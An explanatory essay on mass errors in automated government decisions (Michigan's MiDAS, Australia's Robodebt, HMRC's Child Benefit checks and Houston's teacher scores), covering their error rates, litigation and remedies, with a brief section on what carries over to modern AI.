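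Separate appeals can also hide a shared error. Suppose a faulty rule creates 10,000 false debts, and 500 people appeal to 50 judges over two years. Each judge sees about five of these cases a year among hundreds of others, and each ruling cancels one debt. Only the agency sees all 500, and it can keep using the rule as long as losing appeals costs it less than changing the rule.

### How Michigan accused people of fraud

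In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, issued by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in December 2020, describes how the system worked.

MiDAS compared people's benefits with the wages their employers reported each quarter. The agency asked employers to break those wages down by week. If an employer didn't, the software spread the total evenly over the quarter's 13 weeks. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks and then lost the job would appear to have earned $500 every week, including the eight weeks on benefits.

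A mismatch like this suggests at most an overpayment, whereas fraud requires intent. To decide on intent, MiDAS sent a questionnaire asking whether the person had deliberately given false information and why they had thought they were entitled to benefits. The second question came with a list of answers. MiDAS classified anyone who chose "I needed the money" as having committed fraud, even if they had just denied lying. It did the same to anyone who failed to reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post.

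Many people never saw the questionnaire. MiDAS searched claims from the previous six years, so it often wrote to people who had long since stopped claiming. It either put the questionnaire in their online account and sent an email that didn't mention fraud, or mailed it to their last known address. When letters came back undelivered, the agency kept using the same address. One woman gave the agency her new address, a homeless shelter, but the agency never sent the questionnaire again. She said she learned of the accusation when the state took her tax refund.

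After a fraud finding, people had 30 days to appeal. The agency could demand the benefits back with interest, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount. One claimant's notice listed the same wages, $733.45, for each of 13 weeks, which she attributed to averaging. The agency demanded that she repay $4,706 and pay a penalty of $18,824.

### Where the 93% and 85% error rates come from

Two error rates for MiDAS are in circulation, and they come from different sets of cases.

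| Cases reviewed | Number | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| First batch decided by computer alone, results published in December 2016 | 22,427 | 93% |
| All cases decided by computer, results published in August 2017 | 40,195 | 85% |
| Cases that staff also handled, results published in August 2017 | 22,589 | 44% |

The first figure is based on 20,965 reversals, a count reported in Michigan Building Trades (2017). The other two figures come from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). If the larger set of computer decisions includes the first batch, the agency reversed about 74% of the rest. Across all 62,784 cases in the final review, it reversed about 70%.

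The 85% figure is the better measure of the computer decisions because it covers all of them. But it measures wrong findings of fraud, not overpayment. In most of the reversed cases, the agency concluded that people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't meant to cheat. The reviewers also overturned every finding that rested only on an unanswered questionnaire. That was fair, but it doesn't show that all of those people were innocent.

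Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do* notes that the staff's 44% error rate is not much better than a coin flip. Staff did so badly partly because they followed the same decision trees as the automated system. In an earlier batch of cases that staff had handled, 72% of the reversals involved averaged wages, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Human review doesn't help much if the reviewer has to apply the faulty rule.

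### Nine years of litigation

The agency stopped automatic fraud findings in August 2015, four months after claimants sued state officials in federal court. It also withdrew 8,500 cases that were waiting for a hearing and had its own staff review them. FOX 17 (2015) reported that by September the staff had reviewed 7,328 cases and upheld 582, about 8%. This was probably quicker for the claimants, since the judges had a backlog, but it meant that no judge ruled on the method in those cases.

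That November, the US Department of Labor found that Michigan had broken federal law, partly by averaging wages and by concluding that people intended fraud without having staff assess their intent. In February 2017, the state's unemployment agency settled the federal suit and agreed to review its old findings. It finished in August and began refunding $20.8 million. Only 4,955 cases from the MiDAS period had gone through appeals, so more than nine in ten of the fraud findings would have stood if the agency had waited for people to challenge them.

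Getting compensation for the lost homes and ruined credit took much longer. Five claimants asked the federal court to let them represent everyone whose case had passed through MiDAS, about 67,000 people by their count. Judge David Lawson found strong evidence that the system denied people due process, but he refused the request. No single question would settle all the claims, he found, because some people had received confusing notices while others had received none, and only some had suffered from averaging. He thought a class action might suit people found guilty only because they hadn't returned the questionnaire, but the plaintiffs in that position had other complications, such as having filed for bankruptcy without listing this claim.

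Without a class, the case covered only four people. In 2023 a federal appeals court held that two agency supervisors were immune from their claims. The opinion, reproduced in FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute*, explains that the agency had sent the four people notices before taking any money, and that no earlier case clearly made such notices unlawful.

A separate suit in the state courts, *Bauserman*, succeeded for a narrower group. Michigan Public (2023) reported that it covered people who had paid, or lost tax refunds, without a chance to be heard. After the Michigan Supreme Court ruled for the claimants in July 2022, the state agreed to pay $20 million. A judge gave final approval in January 2024, after the claimants had waited nearly nine years. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) puts the class at about 3,000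 people, so the settlement averages roughly $6,700 each before legal fees.

The two suits suggest that lawyers should define a class by one shared injury. A broader definition nominally covers more people, but it gives the defendant more differences among them to point to.

### Robodebt and the arithmetic of averaging

Australia's Department of Human Services made a similar mistake on a larger scale with Robodebt, a scheme to recover overpaid benefits going back to 2010–11. The department divided people's annual earnings from tax records evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with the earnings they had reported when they claimed.

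Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses her job and correctly reports no earnings while on benefits. The benefit in this example is A$700 a fortnight, and it falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200.

| Each fortnight | First half of the year | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Benefit paid | None claimed | A$700 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
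| Benefit due on averaged earnings | None claimed | A$300 |

A woman's annual earnings of A$26,000 are recorded correctly, and the department correctly calculates that they average A$1,000 a fortnight. But averaging makes it look as though she was overpaid A$400 in each of 13 fortnights, so the department bills her A$5,200 when she owes nothing. Averaging is reliable only for people with steady pay, and people who claim unemployment benefits have usually just lost a job.

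To clear the debt, she has to find payslips that may be several years old. BTW Media notes that officials had used averaging before, and that Robodebt added scale, an online process and the expectation that recipients would supply the missing evidence. Some recipients couldn't even answer the letters because of disability or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

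### Losing in the tribunal without changing the rule

People who appealed often won. From 2016 the Administrative Appeals Tribunal questioned the legal basis for averaging in a series of decisions. The department cancelled or recalculated the debts in those cases but kept using averaging for everyone else.

It could do this quietly because the tribunal's first-level decisions were not public. An appeal to the second level would have made them public, but the government didn't appeal. The Canberra Times reports the Royal Commission's finding that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning" in the rulings it had lost. Each ruling therefore helped only the claimant who had won it, and the next person had to work out the same argument alone.

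Robodebt was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), but the government kept averaging incomes until November 2019, when it faced defeat in the Federal Court. The New Daily (2023) reported that by then the government had wrongly collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 people.

Lawyers filed a class action that same month, and the government settled it a year later for A$1.2 billion. Most of that was refunds and cancelled debts. Only A$112 million was compensation, which came to less than A$300 a person.

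A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported in July 2023. Its recommendations included setting up a system to bring important tribunal decisions to departments' attention and publishing more of those decisions. The Australian Government accepted all 56 recommendations at least in principle, but a welfare group complained in Open Forum's *Key Robodebt RC recommendations still not implemented two years on* that some were outstanding. The inquiry also uncovered evidence about what officials had known, which let the claimants' lawyers reopen the settlement. In September 2025, about ten years after the scheme began, the government agreed, subject to court approval, to pay another A$475 million in compensation, more than four times the original amount.

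### What carries over to modern AI

Neither system used modern AI. MiDAS followed if-then rules and divided by 13, and Robodebt divided by 26. Anyone who knew basic arithmetic could have found the flaw in either, which makes it harder to argue that simple, transparent software is safe.

A language model that reads a million files under one badly worded instruction will repeat its mistake at scale, as happened in Michigan, and its owner can likewise treat silence as an admission or settle the awkward appeals one by one. But finding everyone affected will be harder. Michigan could in principle search for every case with averaged wages because averaging was a separate step that left a trace. A language model that tends to misread irony leaves no such trace, so the agency would have to look for affected people by sampling and rerunning cases, and it might miss some of them.

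### Child Benefit and a faster correction

HMRC's Child Benefit exercise is a more recent example of how fast an agency can undo a mass error. HMRC suspended payments to 23,794 claimants between August and October 2025, and the problem became obvious in mid-October as more parents called. HMRC stopped opening new cases at the end of October and began checking the affected claimants against payroll records. By mid-November it had automatically restored 5,327 payments.

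The National Audit Office calculates that HMRC had by then dealt with 76% of the claims it eventually confirmed as eligible, and with 93% by the end of December. Michigan took two years to finish the equivalent review. HMRC had advantages, including payroll data already in its systems, pressure from Parliament and the press, and no need to wait for a court. It also accepted a parent's word over the telephone, dropping an argument that other agencies have continued to make.

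Even a quick correction meant a long wait for a family that depended on the money. At 2026–27 rates, parents of two children would go without about £450 over ten weeks. HMRC could not tell the auditors how long the average family had waited.

HMRC also told them that staff, not software, had opened each enquiry and suspended each payment. As in Michigan, involving staff did not stop the error, because they were working from the same travel data. At first, no one noticed that the data now covered absences over the past five years instead of the 12 months used in the pilot, because the share of claimants with a match had stayed about the same. As a result, HMRC questioned some parents about absences from before their child was born.

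HMRC restarted the exercise in March 2026 with 50 new cases a week. It now checks payroll records first, includes ferry and Channel Tunnel journeys, leaves out people in Northern Ireland who travel to Ireland, and gives parents at least a month to reply before it suspends anything. These changes should prevent many errors, and starting with few cases limits the harm from any that remain. The first 23,794 cases saved about £60 million gross, compared with the £128 million HMRC had expected in the first year, so it is unclear whether rushing the exercise was worthwhile.

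### Scores that nobody could verify

In Michigan, Australia and Britain, someone could eventually show what had gone wrong, but teachers in Houston, Texas, couldn't because the school district judged them by a secret formula.

From 2011, the district rated teachers partly on how much their students' test results improved compared with the state average. A software company, SAS, calculated the scores and kept its method secret even from the district. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. Seven teachers and their union sued in 2014.

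The *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas explains why a teacher could not check her score. The school district never verified the scores, and the teachers' expert failed to reproduce them despite having far more access than any teacher. The school district had told teachers that it would not correct an individual score, because it would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's result.

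Suppose, as a simplified example, that a teacher's score is her students' improvement minus the average for 100 teachers, and a data error adds 50 points to one teacher's result. The average rises by half a point, so each of the other 99 teachers scores half a point too low. To find the cause, any of them would need the data for all 100 teachers, not just her own students' results.

Judge Stephen Smith ruled in May 2017 that the teachers' due process claim could go ahead. He rejected their other claims, including that the scores were irrational, since the Constitution lets governments use blunt tools. He did not order SAS to reveal its formula. He wrote that if a public agency makes important decisions with a secret algorithm that people can't check, "the proper remedy is to overturn the policy" and leave the trade secrets intact.

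The district settled that October. It agreed not to dismiss teachers over these scores as long as the teachers could not independently test them, and to pay $237,000 in legal costs, according to AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*, a statement from the teachers' national union. The settlement protected every teacher in the district without requiring anyone to prove that a score was wrong. That makes it a useful precedent for people judged by a vendor's AI model, at least when a public body is involved. It did less for teachers who had already left, because the suit did not ask for damages.

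### Comparing the tools

| Tool | Speed | Reach | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class action | Nearly nine years in Michigan, one year from filing to settlement in Australia | About 3,000 people in Michigan, hundreds of thousands in Australia | $20 million in Michigan, A$1.2 billion in Australia at first |
| Regulator's finding | Three months after Michigan stopped automatic findings | Every case that used the practice, if the agency complies | Low for the regulator |
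| Automatic rerun | Two to four weeks at HMRC | 5,327 claimants, or 22% of those suspended | Low if the agency already holds the evidence |
| Reversed burden of proof | Months, in Michigan's 2017 review | Everyone whose case depends on the missing evidence | Some people keep money they weren't owed |
| Compensation on request | Months at HMRC | 51 people by April 2026 | £3,200 |

An automatic rerun should come first, since it is fast and helps people who never complain. It works only if the agency has better evidence than it used the first time. For example, HMRC could not use its payroll check to clear self-employed parents, because they don't appear in payroll records.

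Reversing the burden of proof can help the people whom the rerun misses. Michigan did this for averaged wages, cancelling the fraud finding unless the employer supplied weekly figures. Employers often didn't, so some people who had cheated probably benefited too. If the imaginary agency could document 80% of its correct flags and none of its wrong ones, dropping the undocumented flags would clear all 99,000 innocent people and let off 19,000 guilty ones. That seems a reasonable trade-off once an agency knows that half its flags are wrong. Having to drop undocumented flags also gives the agency a reason to collect better evidence next time.

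*Psyche* argues that auditors or an ombudsman should deal with system-wide faults, because lawsuits depend on who happens to complain. A regulator can act sooner and for more people. But several oversight bodies looked into Robodebt while it was running, and it continued until the government faced a court challenge. Regulators' findings therefore need legal force. For example, a regulator could have the power to suspend the rule, or an audit result could automatically reopen past cases. Class actions remain valuable as a backstop and for getting compensation for harm that a refund doesn't cover.

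### Who is still left out

Michigan's final review covered only cases that nobody had appealed, so it did not reopen the cases of people who had appealed and lost. The class settlement left out most of the roughly 40,000 people wrongly accused, mainly because the state had not taken their money in the way the class definition required. A lawyer for the claimants also worried about people whose older claims MiDAS had reassessed, saying in InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system* that she would hate to think a group going back a decade had no remedy.

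Refunds and settlements don't undo all the harm. Carr describes families who lost homes to foreclosure and were still failing credit checks years later. HMRC offered compensation only to people who could show financial loss or distress, which favours those with the time and confidence to write in.

The people hardest to help are those who never answer. Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* reported that in January 2026 HMRC still had 5,600 open cases in which the claimant had not replied, and that it deemed these people to have left the country. Many probably had, but some may have missed the letters. When Michigan wrote to one woman in 2016 to say it had reconsidered her case, that letter came back undelivered too.
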